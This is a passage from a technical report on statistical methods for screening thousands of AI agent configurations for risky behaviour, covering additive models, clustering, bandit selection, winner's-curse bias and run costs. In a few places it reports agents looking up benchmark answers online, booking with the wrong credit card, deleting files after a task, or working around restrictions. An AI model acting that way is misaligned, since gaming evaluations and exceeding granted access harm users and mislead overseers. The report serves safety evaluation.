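The procedures described so far evaluate each candidate using only its own runs. The lower limit on their total number of runs grows in proportion to the number of candidates, but it assumes that no information is shared between candidates. The 6,000 configurations are combinations of only 76 parts (6 models, 20 scaffolds and 50 prompts), and each part appears in at least 120 configurations. A scaffold that misbehaves with ten prompts will probably misbehave with an eleventh.

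### Replacing 6,000 means with 74 numbers

The simplest way to use the shared parts is an additive model:

failure score = model effect + scaffold effect + prompt effect.

Take the failure rate as the score, and suppose the average configuration fails 10% of the time. If one model adds 4 percentage points, one scaffold 6 and one prompt 5, the predicted failure rate of their combination is 25%, even if nobody has run it. (To keep predictions between 0 and 100%, statisticians usually add the effects on a logarithmic scale of odds.)

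The 76 effects amount to only 74 free parameters, because two kinds of change leave all the sums the same. One is raising every model effect by one point and lowering every scaffold effect by one point. The other is doing the same with model and prompt effects.

If a team spreads N runs evenly over the grid, a prediction from the additive model has a variance of 74σ²/N, compared with 6,000σ²/N for a configuration's own average. With 300,000 runs and failure rates near 10%, the typical error falls from 4.2 percentage points to 0.5. Alternatively, the team could accept the 4.2-point error and do only 3,700 runs. Selection is easier too, because under this model the riskiest configuration must combine the riskiest model, scaffold and prompt.

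All this depends on the effects really adding up. Suppose every configuration fails 10% of the time, except that one prompt causes failures in 70% of runs with one particular scaffold, whatever the model. This affects six configurations. The prompt's average over its 120 configurations is 13%, the scaffold's average over its 300 is 11.2%, and the overall average is 10.06%. The additive model then predicts

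13 + 11.2 − 10.06 = 14.1%

for configurations that really fail 70% of the time. More runs would not help, because the error does not come from noise. In this example 14.1% is still the highest prediction, but in a real grid other prompts and scaffolds would also differ by several points, and many less risky combinations could rank higher. If the prompt and scaffold failed together with only one of the six models, the prediction would be 10.7%.

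Statisticians call such a departure from additivity an interaction. *Screening Strategies in the Presence of Interactions*, by Draguljić, Dean and colleagues, describes understanding interactions as a key step in finding which factors matter when improving products and processes. A team can add a separate effect for every pair of parts, which raises the number of free parameters from 74 to 1,345. These effects would capture the prompt that fails with only one of the scaffolds, but not a failure that also requires a particular model. Low-rank models, which researchers have used to predict language models' scores, allow some interaction with fewer parameters.

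### Grouping candidates that share their luck

Giving two configurations the same files can also correlate the noise in their results, which can greatly reduce the number of runs in a tournament. But most parallel procedures assign candidates to processors at random, so many comparisons are between weakly correlated candidates.

In *Sample-Efficient "Clustering and Conquer" for Parallel Large-Scale Ranking and Selection*, Zhang and Peng (2024) assign strongly correlated candidates to the same processor. In their example with five candidates and ten runs of each, raising the correlation between the best candidate and the others from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the probability of correct selection from 67% to 75%.

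The procedure works as follows:

1. Run every candidate a few times on shared inputs (20 times in the tests) to estimate correlations. The later comparisons do not reuse these runs.
2. Take a random sample of the candidates, such as a tenth. Start with each one as its own group, and keep merging the two groups with the most strongly correlated members until the planned number of clusters remains.
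3. In each cluster, choose as the prototype the candidate that most closely follows the cluster's common ups and downs. Assign every candidate outside the sample to the cluster whose prototype it correlates with most.
4. Send each cluster to one processor, which selects the best member with a standard procedure such as Kim–Nelson or a tournament.
5. Select the best of the cluster winners. If there are too many for one processor, cluster them again and repeat. The permitted error halves in each round.

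The sampling in step 2 keeps the calculation small. A sample of 600 configurations has about 180,000 pairwise correlations, compared with 18 million for all 6,000.

Zhang and Peng's main test resembles the AI grid. The candidates were painkillers made of six chemical parts, with 11 × 8 × 5 × 6 × 11 × 3 = 87,120 possible combinations. A drug's value was the sum of its parts' values, which varied randomly from run to run, so drugs that shared parts had correlated results. On average, Kim–Nelson needed 46% as many runs with clustering as without it, and the tournament needed 68% as many. These figures include the runs used for clustering, and the versions without clustering also used common random numbers.

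With 65,536 drugs, clustering also cut the computing time from 168 to 89 seconds for Kim–Nelson and from 130 to 49 seconds for the tournament, but it made Kim–Nelson slower with 8,192 drugs or fewer. A team whose runs each take a minute could ignore these differences and would care only about the number of runs.

The method does not use the additive structure to predict anything, so it still runs every candidate. Since the 87,120 drugs have only 44 possible parts, an additive model could probably have found the best one with far fewer runs. But clustering guarantees correct selection even if the clusters are poor, provided that results are normally distributed and the best candidate leads by δ. With poor clusters, the team loses only the savings.

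For AI configurations, the difficulty is estimating the correlations. An initial 20 runs of each of 6,000 configurations would take 120,000 runs in total. If each configuration failed 10% of the time, about 12% of them would have no failures in those runs, so the team could not calculate any correlations for them.

Zhang and Peng also tested the method with a fixed budget, on 100,000 neural networks for recognizing images. Each run measured a network's accuracy on 32 images. Two standard rules for dividing the budget almost never picked the best network, and a fixed-budget tournament picked it less than 5% of the time. With clustering, the two standard rules picked it more than ten times as often, and both beat the tournament. For one stage, however, Zhang and Peng averaged the success rates of the separate processors, so their figures only approximate the chance of finding the best network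 overall.

### Learning from neighbours on a grid

Other methods use one candidate's results to predict another's mean. *Gaussian Markov Random Fields for Discrete Optimization via Simulation* (Salemi, Song and colleagues, 2019) presents one for problems where runs are so slow that only a small fraction of the candidates can be tried. The method requires settings with a natural order, such as the number of machines on a production line or the number of steps an AI agent may take.

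A Gaussian Markov random field treats the unknown means as a single draw from a joint normal distribution. Two candidates are neighbours if they differ by one step in one setting. If the means of all of a candidate's neighbours were known, candidates further away would add no information. The candidate's expected mean would then be

μ + Σ θⱼ(yⱼ − μ),

where μ is the overall mean, the yⱼ are the neighbours' means, and θⱼ measures how closely neighbours in that direction resemble each other. If μ is 10%, each θⱼ is 0.24 and the four neighbours fail 18%, 20%, 22% and 24% of the time, the expected failure rate is 20.6%. In practice the neighbours' means are also uncertain, so the algorithm calculates predictions for the whole grid together.

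The search begins with a small, well-spread set of candidates, whose results the algorithm uses to estimate μ and the θⱼ. It then calculates each candidate's expected improvement, which is the average amount by which the candidate would beat the current leader, counting zero if it would not. This equals

DΦ(D/s) + sφ(D/s),

where D is the candidate's predicted mean minus the leader's, s is the standard deviation of this difference, and Φ and φ are the cumulative normal distribution and its density. Suppose that two configurations are both predicted to fail 5 points less often than the leader. If s is 5 points, the expected improvement is 0.42 points, but if s is 2 points, it is only 0.004. The algorithm therefore runs the more uncertain configuration first. At each step it runs the leader and the candidate with the highest expected improvement, updates the predictions, and stops when no expected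 improvement exceeds δ.

Updating the whole grid at every step is slow. In *Rapid Discrete Optimization via Simulation with Gaussian Markov Random Fields*, Semelhago, Nelson and colleagues (2021) sped up the search by updating only the 50 most promising candidates for about 50 steps at a time, and the whole grid in between. They tested this on 22,500 inventory policies, with δ set to one cent. The average time fell from 7,375 to 471 seconds, but the search still took just under 20,000 steps, so the new version saves computing time but not runs. In another test, where runs took up half of the original algorithm's time, the original was slightly faster. The original would probably be fast enough for AI agents that need minutes per attempt.

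The search needs fewer runs because of the random field. Each step used 4 to 12 runs, so the whole search took about 80,000 to 240,000. In the tests described earlier, bi-PASS and the Good Selection Procedure each used 1.2 million runs for the same number of inventory policies. The comparison is rough because the aims and settings differed.

The stopping rule is reliable only if the estimated field is accurate. Although δ was one cent, the chosen policy's true cost averaged between one and six cents above the minimum of about $106, depending on the version of the algorithm. In one of the 30 repetitions, the first sample was misleading about the costs, and the search stopped after one step with a policy that cost $8.51 more than the best one. Semelhago and colleagues left this repetition out of their averages.

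Prompts and scaffolds have no natural order, so the published method does not apply to them directly. A team could treat configurations that differ in only one part as neighbours, giving each configuration 73 neighbours, but these tests do not show how well that would work.

### Ruling out candidates that nobody has run

*Plausible Optima* (Plumlee and Nelson, 2018) proposed plausible screening, which needs no probability distribution for the unknown means. Instead, the user specifies a property of the function that links settings to means, such as a limit on how fast it can change. The procedure drops a candidate if no function with this property could both fit the data and make that candidate the best.

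Suppose a team knows that allowing an agent one more step changes its failure rate by at most one percentage point. The agent fails 5% of the time with a limit of 10 steps and 30% of the time with a limit of 40. With a limit of 34 steps, it then fails at most 5 + 24 = 29% of the time, so the team can rule out every limit below 35 as the riskiest after testing only two limits. The one-shot screening of Zhao and Eckman assumes no such relation between candidates, so it cannot drop a candidate without running it.

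Real averages are noisy, so Eckman, Plumlee and Nelson (2020), in *Plausible Screening Using Functional Properties for Simulations with Large Solution Spaces*, allow the function to miss them by a certain amount. In the version they recommend, the procedure measures the largest miss,

max √nᵢ |Ȳᵢ − mᵢ|/Sᵢ,

where Ȳᵢ is the average of nᵢ runs of candidate i, Sᵢ is their standard deviation, and mᵢ is the value of the function. To test whether a candidate could be the best, the procedure searches for the function that makes the largest miss as small as possible while ranking that candidate first. If even this function misses by more than a cutoff, the candidate drops out. With 100 candidates run 100 times each and 95% confidence, the cutoff is about 3.6 standard errors. It depends on how many candidates the team runs, but not on how many it wants to screen.

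If results are normally distributed, the procedure keeps the best candidate with probability at least 1 − α, for the same reason as in one-shot screening. But this guarantee covers only functions with the assumed property.

Eckman and colleagues tested the method on 316,251 ways of dividing 50 units of resources among five production stations. Earlier work had proved that the expected completion time is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards along a straight line between two designs. They ran 100 designs 100 times each. With the recommended measure of fit, these 10,000 runs were enough to rule out 80% of all the designs, leaving almost 62,000. Two other measures ruled out 61% and 78%. The results come from a single repetition.

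In a smaller test with 200 order quantities for a shop, Eckman and colleagues ran only five quantities, 80 times each. Plausible screening kept the best quantity in all 3,000 repetitions. Screen-to-the-Best had to spread the same 400 runs over all 200 quantities, and in 94% of repetitions it could not eliminate any. But even with more runs, plausible screening can eliminate only so many quantities, because knowing the exact results for five would still leave many others that could be the best.

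Researchers derived convexity for the production line from equations, but nobody can do that for a language model's failure rate. The team could instead assume that the additive model holds. It would then drop a configuration if no set of 74 numbers could both fit the data and make that configuration the riskiest. The team could also allow for interactions of up to, say, 5 points, which would leave more configurations but reduce the chance of dropping the riskiest one.

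### Testing the assumed structure

Additive models, random fields and plausible screening all reduce the number of runs needed, but their guarantees hold only if the structure they assume is correct. If it is wrong, extra runs may make the results more misleading. In the example of the prompt that fails with only one scaffold, more runs would bring the additive prediction closer to 14%, and the six configurations that actually fail 70% of the time would look more reliably safe.

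A team can test the structure by setting aside a random sample of combinations, fitting the model without them, and then running them to compare their averages with the model's predictions. The sample has to be random because combinations that resemble those used in the fit would make the predictions look more accurate than they are.

For example, the team could set aside 300 of the 6,000 configurations and run each one 50 times, which takes 15,000 runs. At failure rates near 10%, noise alone gives the averages a typical error of 4.2 points. If the typical difference from the predictions is also about 4.2 points, the model fits well overall. If it is 6.5 points, the predictions themselves are typically wrong by about

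√(6.5² − 4.2²) = 5 points.

The test is much weaker at detecting rare exceptions. A random sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including at least one of the six configurations that fail 70% of the time. Even if none of the 300 shows a large interaction, up to about 58 of the 6,000 could have one, at 95% confidence. For a 95% chance of including at least one of the six, the team would need to set aside about 2,360 configurations. A good average fit is therefore weak evidence about the riskiest configuration, which may be risky because of an interaction.

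A planned sample can find some interactions with fewer runs. There are 1,000 pairs of scaffold and prompt, so the team could run each pair 20 times with a single model, for 20,000 runs. The pair that fails 70% of the time would have about 14 failures, while the highest count among the others would typically be about 7. But if the failure occurs with only one of the six models, and the model for each pair is picked at random, the team has a five-in-six chance of missing it.

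Plausible screening offers another possible test of the assumed property. If no function with that property fits the data within the cutoff, the property is doubtful. Eckman and colleagues suggest using their measure of fit in this way but have not fully developed the idea. Passing the test would not prove the assumption true, since a function can fit 100 tested candidates and still be wrong about the rest.

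## What have searches over models, prompts and scaffolds shown so far?

Adaptive selection among AI systems usually finds a good candidate with a small fraction of the compute needed to test them all. But the published searches have been much smaller than a grid of 6,000 configurations, or have used runs that need much less compute. One search chose among 2,200 language models, but each run was a single answer to a question. Searches over prompts had up to 205 candidates, and searches over AI agents had up to 61. Nearly all the searches were for the most capable candidate, not the riskiest.

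### What agent runs cost

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested 9 models on 9 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically scored tasks, in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Using hundreds of virtual machines in parallel cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours. At this price, 300,000 runs for the 6,000 configurations would cost about $550,000. The 9.5 million runs that an all-pairs comparison might need would cost about $17.5 million.

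Costs differ widely between models. In June 2026, one pass through the 165 tasks of GAIA, which combine web search with reasoning, cost $1,305 with Claude 5 ($7.91 per task) and $122 with GPT-5.5 ($0.74 per task), according to *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026). If the Good Selection Procedure's rule for batch sizes used cost instead of time, a configuration using Claude 5 would get about 30% as many runs as an equally noisy one using GPT-5.5.

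A team that plans this way should check its cost records. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) recalculated the leaderboard's costs from the amount of text each agent had processed. The results typically agreed with the published costs, but one cost published as $489 came to $42 when recalculated, apparently because the log had counted reused text twice.

### Models and scaffolds interact

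Kapoor and colleagues tested at most two scaffolds on any benchmark, so their data are far from a full grid. The cleanest comparison runs the same models in scaffolds built for one benchmark and in a general-purpose scaffold. The specialised scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing scientific papers and in 11 of 12 on repairing software, but the general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24.

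On a web-navigation benchmark, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold, while OpenAI models did better with SeeAct. An additive statistical model can't describe this interaction. Kapoor and colleagues also contrast a $171 evaluation with a $1,577 one of nearly equal accuracy on this benchmark. The two differ in both model and scaffold, so the ninefold difference does not measure the effect of the scaffold alone.

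*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used results from 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on 8 benchmarks to test how well agents' full results can be predicted from a subset of the tasks. For unfamiliar scaffolds, the predicted scores became much less accurate, but the predicted rankings stayed reliable. A ranking is enough to choose a candidate, but a team that has to report the chosen configuration's failure rate would still need to run it on a representative set of tasks.

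### Choosing among models and prompts

Li and colleagues trace the use of upper-confidence-bound rules for prompts to at least 2023. In 2024, Shi, Yang and colleagues proposed best-arm identification for choosing prompts on a limited budget. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) lists several later bandit methods for prompts.

Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024), in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, tested UCB-E on six sets of 103 to 205 candidates. The candidates were language models, models with different sampling settings, or prompts for a single model. Zhou and colleagues already had every candidate's score on every question, so they could replay each search 50 times and check its choice. On a set with 153 models and 805 instructions, UCB-E needed 8% of the possible runs to pick the best model, or one practically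 as good, in every replay. Methods that chose runs at random needed 80–90%.

Prompts were harder to separate than models, probably because prompts for the same model tend to perform alike. Zhou and colleagues measure difficulty by summing the inverse squared gaps between the best candidate and each of the others. The sum was about 4,500 for the 153 models and 107,000 for 205 prompts on school mathematics problems. The search over prompts needed more than 20% of the possible runs.

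Their second method also predicts the missing scores. It uses the simplest kind of low-rank model, which gives each candidate and each question one number, roughly an ability and an easiness, and multiplies the two. The method fits 64 versions of the model to random parts of the data, then runs the question on which they disagree most. This saved about another 10% of all possible runs on the hardest sets, while plain UCB-E was slightly better on easy ones. Both methods ran questions in batches of 32. Batches of 128 made the selection much worse, so the methods may work poorly when spread across a thousand parallel workers.

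Predicted scores can also mislead the search. Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026), in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, correct for this in a procedure called PULSE. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and a model has answered 120 of the first 200 correctly. The low-rank model predicts 500 correct answers on the other 800, which would make the score 62%. PULSE now runs a random batch of 64 new questions. The predictions imply 40 correct answers, but the model gives only 36, so the predictions are too high by 4/64 per question, or 50 answers over all 800. The corrected estimate is

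(120 + 500 − 50)/1,000 = 57%.

Because the batch is random, the correction is right on average even if the predictions are poor. A single correction is noisy, so PULSE averages the estimates from successive batches. It also multiplies the predictions by a weight between 0 and 1, and lowers this weight when the predictions have been unhelpful. With the best possible weight, the variance is at most 1 − ρ² times what it would be without the predictions, where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

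The test data covered 4,400 models. Tolochinsky and colleagues used the older half to learn about the questions and searched among the newer 2,200. They also formed pools of 1,000 strong models in which the best model led by about 1, 2 or 3 percentage points. PULSE needed up to 46% fewer runs than UCB-E to find the best model 95% of the time. A version that treated the predictions as real scores did worst throughout, even worse than using no predictions.

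A safety team would rarely have such a head start, because it would need complete results from thousands of earlier configurations on the same tasks. Both papers also prove a lower bound on the chance of finding the best candidate, but both bounds fall below zero with the numbers of candidates and runs used in the experiments, so they offer no assurance in practice.

Two other studies had only a few candidates. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) reports that, in a search over six system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives), a rule favouring the largest immediate gain concentrated on a few prompts early and left others almost untested. *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards* (2025) covers a choice among three commercial models and uses a free model's answers as a signal of how hard each question is. A safety team could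 do something similar by running a cheap model on every task first, provided that the same tasks lead both the cheap model and the model being tested to misbehave.

### Choosing among agents

Srinivasan and Menzies simulated searches among 15 to 61 agents per benchmark by replaying the leaderboard's records. Their main method, successive halving, is closely related to sequential halving and aims to spend the same amount of money on each surviving agent within a round.

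A choice counted as a success if the agent's running cost stayed under a set limit and a statistical test could not distinguish its accuracy from the best affordable agent's. The table shows the cost of succeeding 80% of the time, compared with running all candidates on randomly chosen tasks. The last column uses a stricter standard, picking the most accurate affordable agent, with a quarter of the cost of a full evaluation.

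| Benchmark | Candidates | Tasks | Successive halving | Random tasks | Exact best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 34 | 48 | $354 | $756 | 60.5% |
| USACO | 15 | 307 | $73 | $73 | 91% |
| SciCode | 38 | 65 | $25 | $25 | 99.7% |
| CORE-Bench | 61 | 45 | $744 | $1,292 | 58% |
| GAIA | 35 | 165 | $1,172 | Not reached | 79% |
| TAU-bench Airline | 47 | 50 | $156 | $235 | 58% |
| AssistantBench | 32 | 33 | $82 | $201 | 75% |

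On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of software repair tasks, $354 is 6.55% of the $5,400 cost of a full evaluation. But the standard for success is lenient, because the benchmarks are small. If two agents disagree on m tasks and the same agent wins all of them, the test gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)^m, which is below 5% only if m is at least 6. With 48 tasks, the smallest gap that can be significant is therefore 6/48, or 12.5 percentage points. On SciCode, the test found no significant difference between any two agents after correction for multiple comparisons, so every affordable choice counted as a success.

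Meeting the stricter standard of finding the single best agent is much harder. On the software repairs, successive halving missed the best agent about 40% of the time even at a quarter of the full cost, although the agents it chose were on average only 1.4 points less accurate than the best. A safety team using this test would need at least 120 tasks to detect a 5-point difference, and many more if the agents fail on different tasks.

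These simulations also assumed that the searcher knew the cost of each run beforehand. Without that knowledge, successive halving was cheapest on four of the seven benchmarks, instead of cheapest or tied for cheapest on all seven. Srinivasan and Menzies also tried a method that learns from features of the configurations, such as the model family and the scaffold. Reaching the same target on the software repairs cost $942 with this method. However, it required complete evaluations, whereas successive halving could be run one task at a time, so the result does not show that the features are uninformative.

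### Savings that could hide rare harm

Other researchers reduce the number of tasks instead of the number of candidates. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), rankings based on 15 tasks per benchmark had an average correlation of 0.932 with the full ranking, at an estimated 82% lower cost. With 30 tasks, the correlation was 0.976. These correlations measure agreement across the whole ranking, so the top candidate can still change.

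Ndzomga recommends keeping only tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents have solved, which removed 44–70% of the tasks and largely preserved the rankings. Very easy and very hard tasks do little to show which agent is more capable. In a search for harm, the same filter could remove the most important tasks. If typical configurations misbehave 10% of the time, most tasks would fall below the 30% limit, including any on which only one unusual configuration is dangerous.

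Shi and colleagues save money by stopping runs early. They trained two classifiers, one to predict success and the other to predict failure, on more than 21,000 recorded runs from three benchmarks, with 16, 37 and 22 agents respectively. A run ends as soon as either classifier's confidence is high enough. On software repairs by agents that were not in the training data, this stopped about 35% of runs early and saved 26% of all steps. The predictions were right 95% of the time, and an agent's measured success rate changed by 1.1 percentage points on average.

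In one recorded run, the agent made the correct repair at step 23 and kept testing until step 45, though Shi and colleagues point out that the result was already clear at step 23. A safety team would still need to watch the remaining 22 steps, since an agent that has finished its task can go on to delete files.

### Selection with human raters

When people have to judge the results, their time is the scarce resource. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence. Human raters had already judged whether the evidence supported each system's answers to 1,000 questions, and every answer had an automatic score. Liu and colleagues simulated a team that could collect only 250 human judgements per system.

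The simplest procedure divides each system's answers into ten groups by automatic score and samples each group in proportion to its size. A more elaborate procedure collects more human judgements from groups where the automatic scores suggest those judgements will vary. It estimated the quality of 17 of the 19 systems more accurately, and the share of system pairs in the wrong order fell from 6.68% to 6.41%. But the chance of picking the best system also fell, from 99.07% to 98.67%, so the wrong system was picked over 40% more often.

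This can happen because the choice of a winner depends mainly on a few close competitors, while the other two measures cover all the systems. An automatic judge can also be confidently wrong. For one system, nearly perfect scores cut the highest-scoring group's share from 25 judgements to 5, although human raters rejected 23% of the answers in that group. A team that has people check transcripts flagged by an automatic judge could make the same mistake. If the goal is to pick a winner, Liu and colleagues advise comparing procedures by how often they pick the right one.

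*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) examines whether raters should judge items one at a time or in pairs. It uses simulations with 10 to 160 items, and language models are only one of the applications it mentions. Its method mostly used single ratings at first, then compared pairs of items near the cutoff. With single ratings alone, the loss in quality was 1.3 to 16 times as large as with the mixture. Pairwise comparisons alone did about as well as the mixture when a comparison cost twice as much as a rating, but worse when it cost three times as much. Reviewers of AI transcripts could likewise mark each one as harmful or harmless, then compare the worst cases.

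### Do failed runs take longer?

A procedure that uses results as they arrive can be biased if a run's outcome is related to its duration. Agents tend to work longer when they fail. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that failed runs of three coding agents were 12.6–82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and the benchmark. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) reports the same pattern for every coding agent it covers, with failed runs 14.0–111.9% longer.

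The amount of text processed shows a similar pattern. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compares seven scaffolds and five models on one software task. The median failed run took in about 182,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with 82,000 for the median completed run.

Task difficulty explains part of the relationship. In the leaderboard's software repairs, tasks that fewer than 30% of agents solved cost 1.69 times as much per attempt as those of medium difficulty. *Beyond Resolution Rates* therefore also compares agents on the same task, using 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. In this comparison the relationship reversed, and successful agents took about 10% more steps. *Failure as a Process* (2026) attributes the same finding, across 9,374 runs, to Mehtiyev and Assunção, but it is probably citing the same study.

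The reversal does not remove the bias. If workers run one configuration on a random mix of tasks, the easy tasks tend to finish first, so the early results look too successful. In the earlier model of exponential durations, suppose that a configuration truly fails 10% of the time. The failure rate among the first results would be 8.9% if failures take 14% longer than successes, and 5.0% if they take 112% longer.

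A team that gives every configuration the same tasks needs to know whether a configuration's failed attempts at a task take longer than its successful attempts at the same task. The comparison in *Beyond Resolution Rates* is between different agents, so it does not show this. Steps and tokens are also only rough substitutes for time. Kapoor and colleagues warn that their own timings may be distorted because AI providers limit how many requests a user can send at once.

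All these studies count a run as failed if the agent did not complete its task. The lengths of harmful runs could follow a quite different pattern. An agent that deletes the wrong folder may finish quickly, and one that works its way around a restriction may take hours.

### Screening for risk

None of these studies screened AI configurations for risk using a parallel procedure with a selection guarantee. The evidence is mostly about capability and prompt quality, and much of it comes from replaying old results.

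The closest attempt is *STEMMA* (2026), which tests whether adversarial conversations can make a language model inconsistent about its own identity. In its low-cost version, 12 prompts each get two conversations with the model under test. The other 36 of the 60 conversations go mostly to the prompts that have worked best so far, though any prompt can still be chosen. This search for failures is adaptive but small. A prompt that works 30% of the time has a 49% chance of not working in either of its first two conversations, after which it would get few others. An average over all 60 conversations would also overstate how often the model fails under an even mix of prompts.

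Kapoor and colleagues looked for risky behaviour by having language models read 1,634 agent transcripts from 36 combinations of model and scaffold on three benchmarks. They checked a sample of the findings by hand. Some agents had looked up the answers online. In a separate analysis of the airline benchmark, some agents had booked flights with the wrong credit card. The researchers did not try to identify the riskiest combination.

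Their findings also show why a safety team can't find the riskiest configuration just by searching for the lowest score on a capability benchmark. In about 40% of failed tasks, the agent had run into a technical obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file, so a search for the highest failure rate would tend to find broken scaffolds. Web benchmarks also give the same score of zero to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. A selection procedure can find the riskiest configuration only if each run's score separates harm from failure to complete the task.

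## How would one screen 6,000 AI configurations for risk?

The best design depends on whether the team wants the single riskiest configuration or a list of all the risky ones. The calculations below illustrate both cases for the grid of 6 models, 20 scaffolds and 50 prompts. They use invented failure rates, and a real team would not know the true rates beforehand. The team has decided in advance what counts as harmful, and each run scores 1 for harm and 0 otherwise.

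### Finding the single riskiest configuration

Suppose the team accepts a 5% chance of error (α = 0.05) and wants to detect differences of at least 5 percentage points (δ = 0.05). It uses asymptotic parallel selection, which compares configurations on all the results that have arrived. For 6,000 configurations, the procedure's constant a is 11.0. The cap from Luo and colleagues is 2a(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)/δ² runs per configuration. With both variances at their maximum of 0.25, that is about 4,400 runs per configuration, or 26 million for the whole grid.

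Most configurations drop out much earlier. For a configuration whose failure rate is Δ below the leader's, the earlier estimate of the number of runs becomes, with unequal variances,

n ≈ (σᵢ² + σⱼ²)a/[δ(Δ + δ/2)].

Against a leader that fails 35% of the time, the formula gives these numbers:

| True failure rate | Runs before dropping out |
|---|---|
| 5% | 186 |
| 10% | 254 |
| 20% | 487 |
| 30% | 1,280 |
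| 34% | 2,840 |

If all the other configurations failed 5% of the time, the search would take about 1.1 million runs. At $1.84 per run, the average on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, that would cost about $2 million.

The guarantee behind this rule holds only as δ approaches zero. Because scores of 0 and 1 are bounded, the team can get a guarantee that holds at δ = 0.05 by making three changes. It sets both variances to their maximum of 0.25, compares configurations on equal numbers of runs, taken in the order they started, and raises a to log((k − 1)/α), or 11.7. By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound for averages of bounded scores, the chance that a given rival eliminates the best configuration is then at most e^(−a). The cap rises only to about 4,700 runs, but a configuration that fails 5% of the time now takes 360 runs to eliminate instead of 186. The whole search would take about 2.2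 million runs.

### Finding every high-risk configuration

Suppose that 5,950 configurations fail 3% of the time and 50 fail 30% of the time. A search for the one that fails most often would take over a million runs and identify only one of the 50. A team that wants to fix all 50 can do better with a short screening round, followed by longer tests of the configurations that look risky.

The team runs every configuration 20 times and keeps those with at least two failures. The chance that a configuration with failure rate p has fewer than two is

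(1 − p)²⁰ + 20p(1 − p)¹⁹.

This probability is 88% at a 3% rate, so about 12% of the ordinary configurations, or 713, survive. It is 0.8% at a 30% rate, so 99.2% of the risky ones survive. The team then runs each of the roughly 760 survivors 100 more times. The total is 120,000 + 76,000 = 196,000 runs, whereas running every configuration 120 times would take 720,000.

The 100 follow-up runs separate the two groups almost perfectly. If the team classifies a configuration as risky when it fails at least 15 times in those runs, the chance of any mistake among the survivors is below 1%. Nearly all the danger lies in the screening round. Each risky configuration has a 99.2% chance of surviving it, but the chance that all 50 survive is only 68%, if their results are independent. The number of screening runs and the cutoff determine the trade-off:

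| Screening runs | Failures needed to survive | Survivors | Total runs | Chance that all 50 risky ones survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2,764 | 396,000 | 96% |
| 20 | 2 | 763 | 196,000 | 68% |
| 20 | 3 | 173 | 137,000 | 16% |
| 30 | 3 | 407 | 221,000 | 90% |

Thirty screening runs with a cutoff of three failures look like a good choice. Compared with 20 runs and a cutoff of two, this option takes about 24,000 more runs and reduces the expected number of missed configurations from 0.38 to 0.11. That comes to roughly 90,000 runs, or $160,000, for each additional risky configuration found. Following Chick and colleagues, the team could weigh this price against the harm one undetected configuration could do.

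The savings depend on ordinary configurations rarely failing. If they failed 10% of the time, 61% of them would have at least two failures in 20 runs, and the total would rise to about 490,000 runs. Raising the cutoff to four failures would let only 13% of them through, but the team would also lose about five of the 50 risky configurations. The team could estimate the typical failure rate from a pilot with a few hundred randomly chosen configurations before setting the cutoff.

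### Failures that happen once in a thousand runs

Short screening rounds usually miss rare failures. A configuration that causes harm with probability 1 in 1,000 has no failures in 98% of 20-run samples. If the screen keeps only configurations with at least two failures, it will keep this one about once in 5,000 screens. Yet the configuration would cause about a thousand harmful incidents in a million uses.

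The team would need 2,995 runs of that configuration for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Testing all 6,000 configurations that often would take 18 million runs and cost about $33 million.

The total across the grid contains more information. If every configuration failed once in 1,000 runs, the 120,000 screening runs would produce about 120 failures. The team would learn that rare harm occurs, even though only about one configuration would reach the cutoff of two failures. It should read the transcripts of all failures, including those from configurations that drop out. If many involve the same scaffold, the team can test that scaffold further. A more frequent warning sign, such as an attempt to get access the task does not require, could also help, but the team would have to show that it precedes the harm.

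### Why the highest estimate is too high

Some configurations survive the screening round because of bad luck. In the illustration, the ordinary configurations that survive failed in 11% of their screening runs on average, although their true failure rate is 3%. If the team changed these configurations' prompts and reran them, the measured rate would fall to about 3% even if the changes had no effect. To measure whether a fix works, the team has to compare new runs with the fix against new runs without it.

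Picking the highest value from a list causes the same bias. The 50 risky configurations each truly fail 30% of the time. After 100 follow-up runs each, their measured failure rates would average about 30%, but the highest would be around 40%.

A formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected excess when true values and noise are both roughly normal:

(1 − h²)σκ.

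Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured rates across configurations, h² is the share of their variance that comes from true differences, and κ is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution, about 3.7 for 6,000 draws. Suppose true failure rates scatter around 10% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the team runs each configuration 50 times. The measurement noise then has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, σ is 5.2 points and h² is one third, so the excess is about 13 points. The top configuration would have a measured failure rate of about 29% and a true rate of about 16%.

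The winner's score can be far too high even with few candidates. In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) tested eight configurations of one language model, which differed in randomness, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. They repeatedly drew 64 questions from a large benchmark and picked the configuration with the highest score. The winner's score was on average 3.1 points too high when all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, and 18.9 points too high when each answered its own eight.

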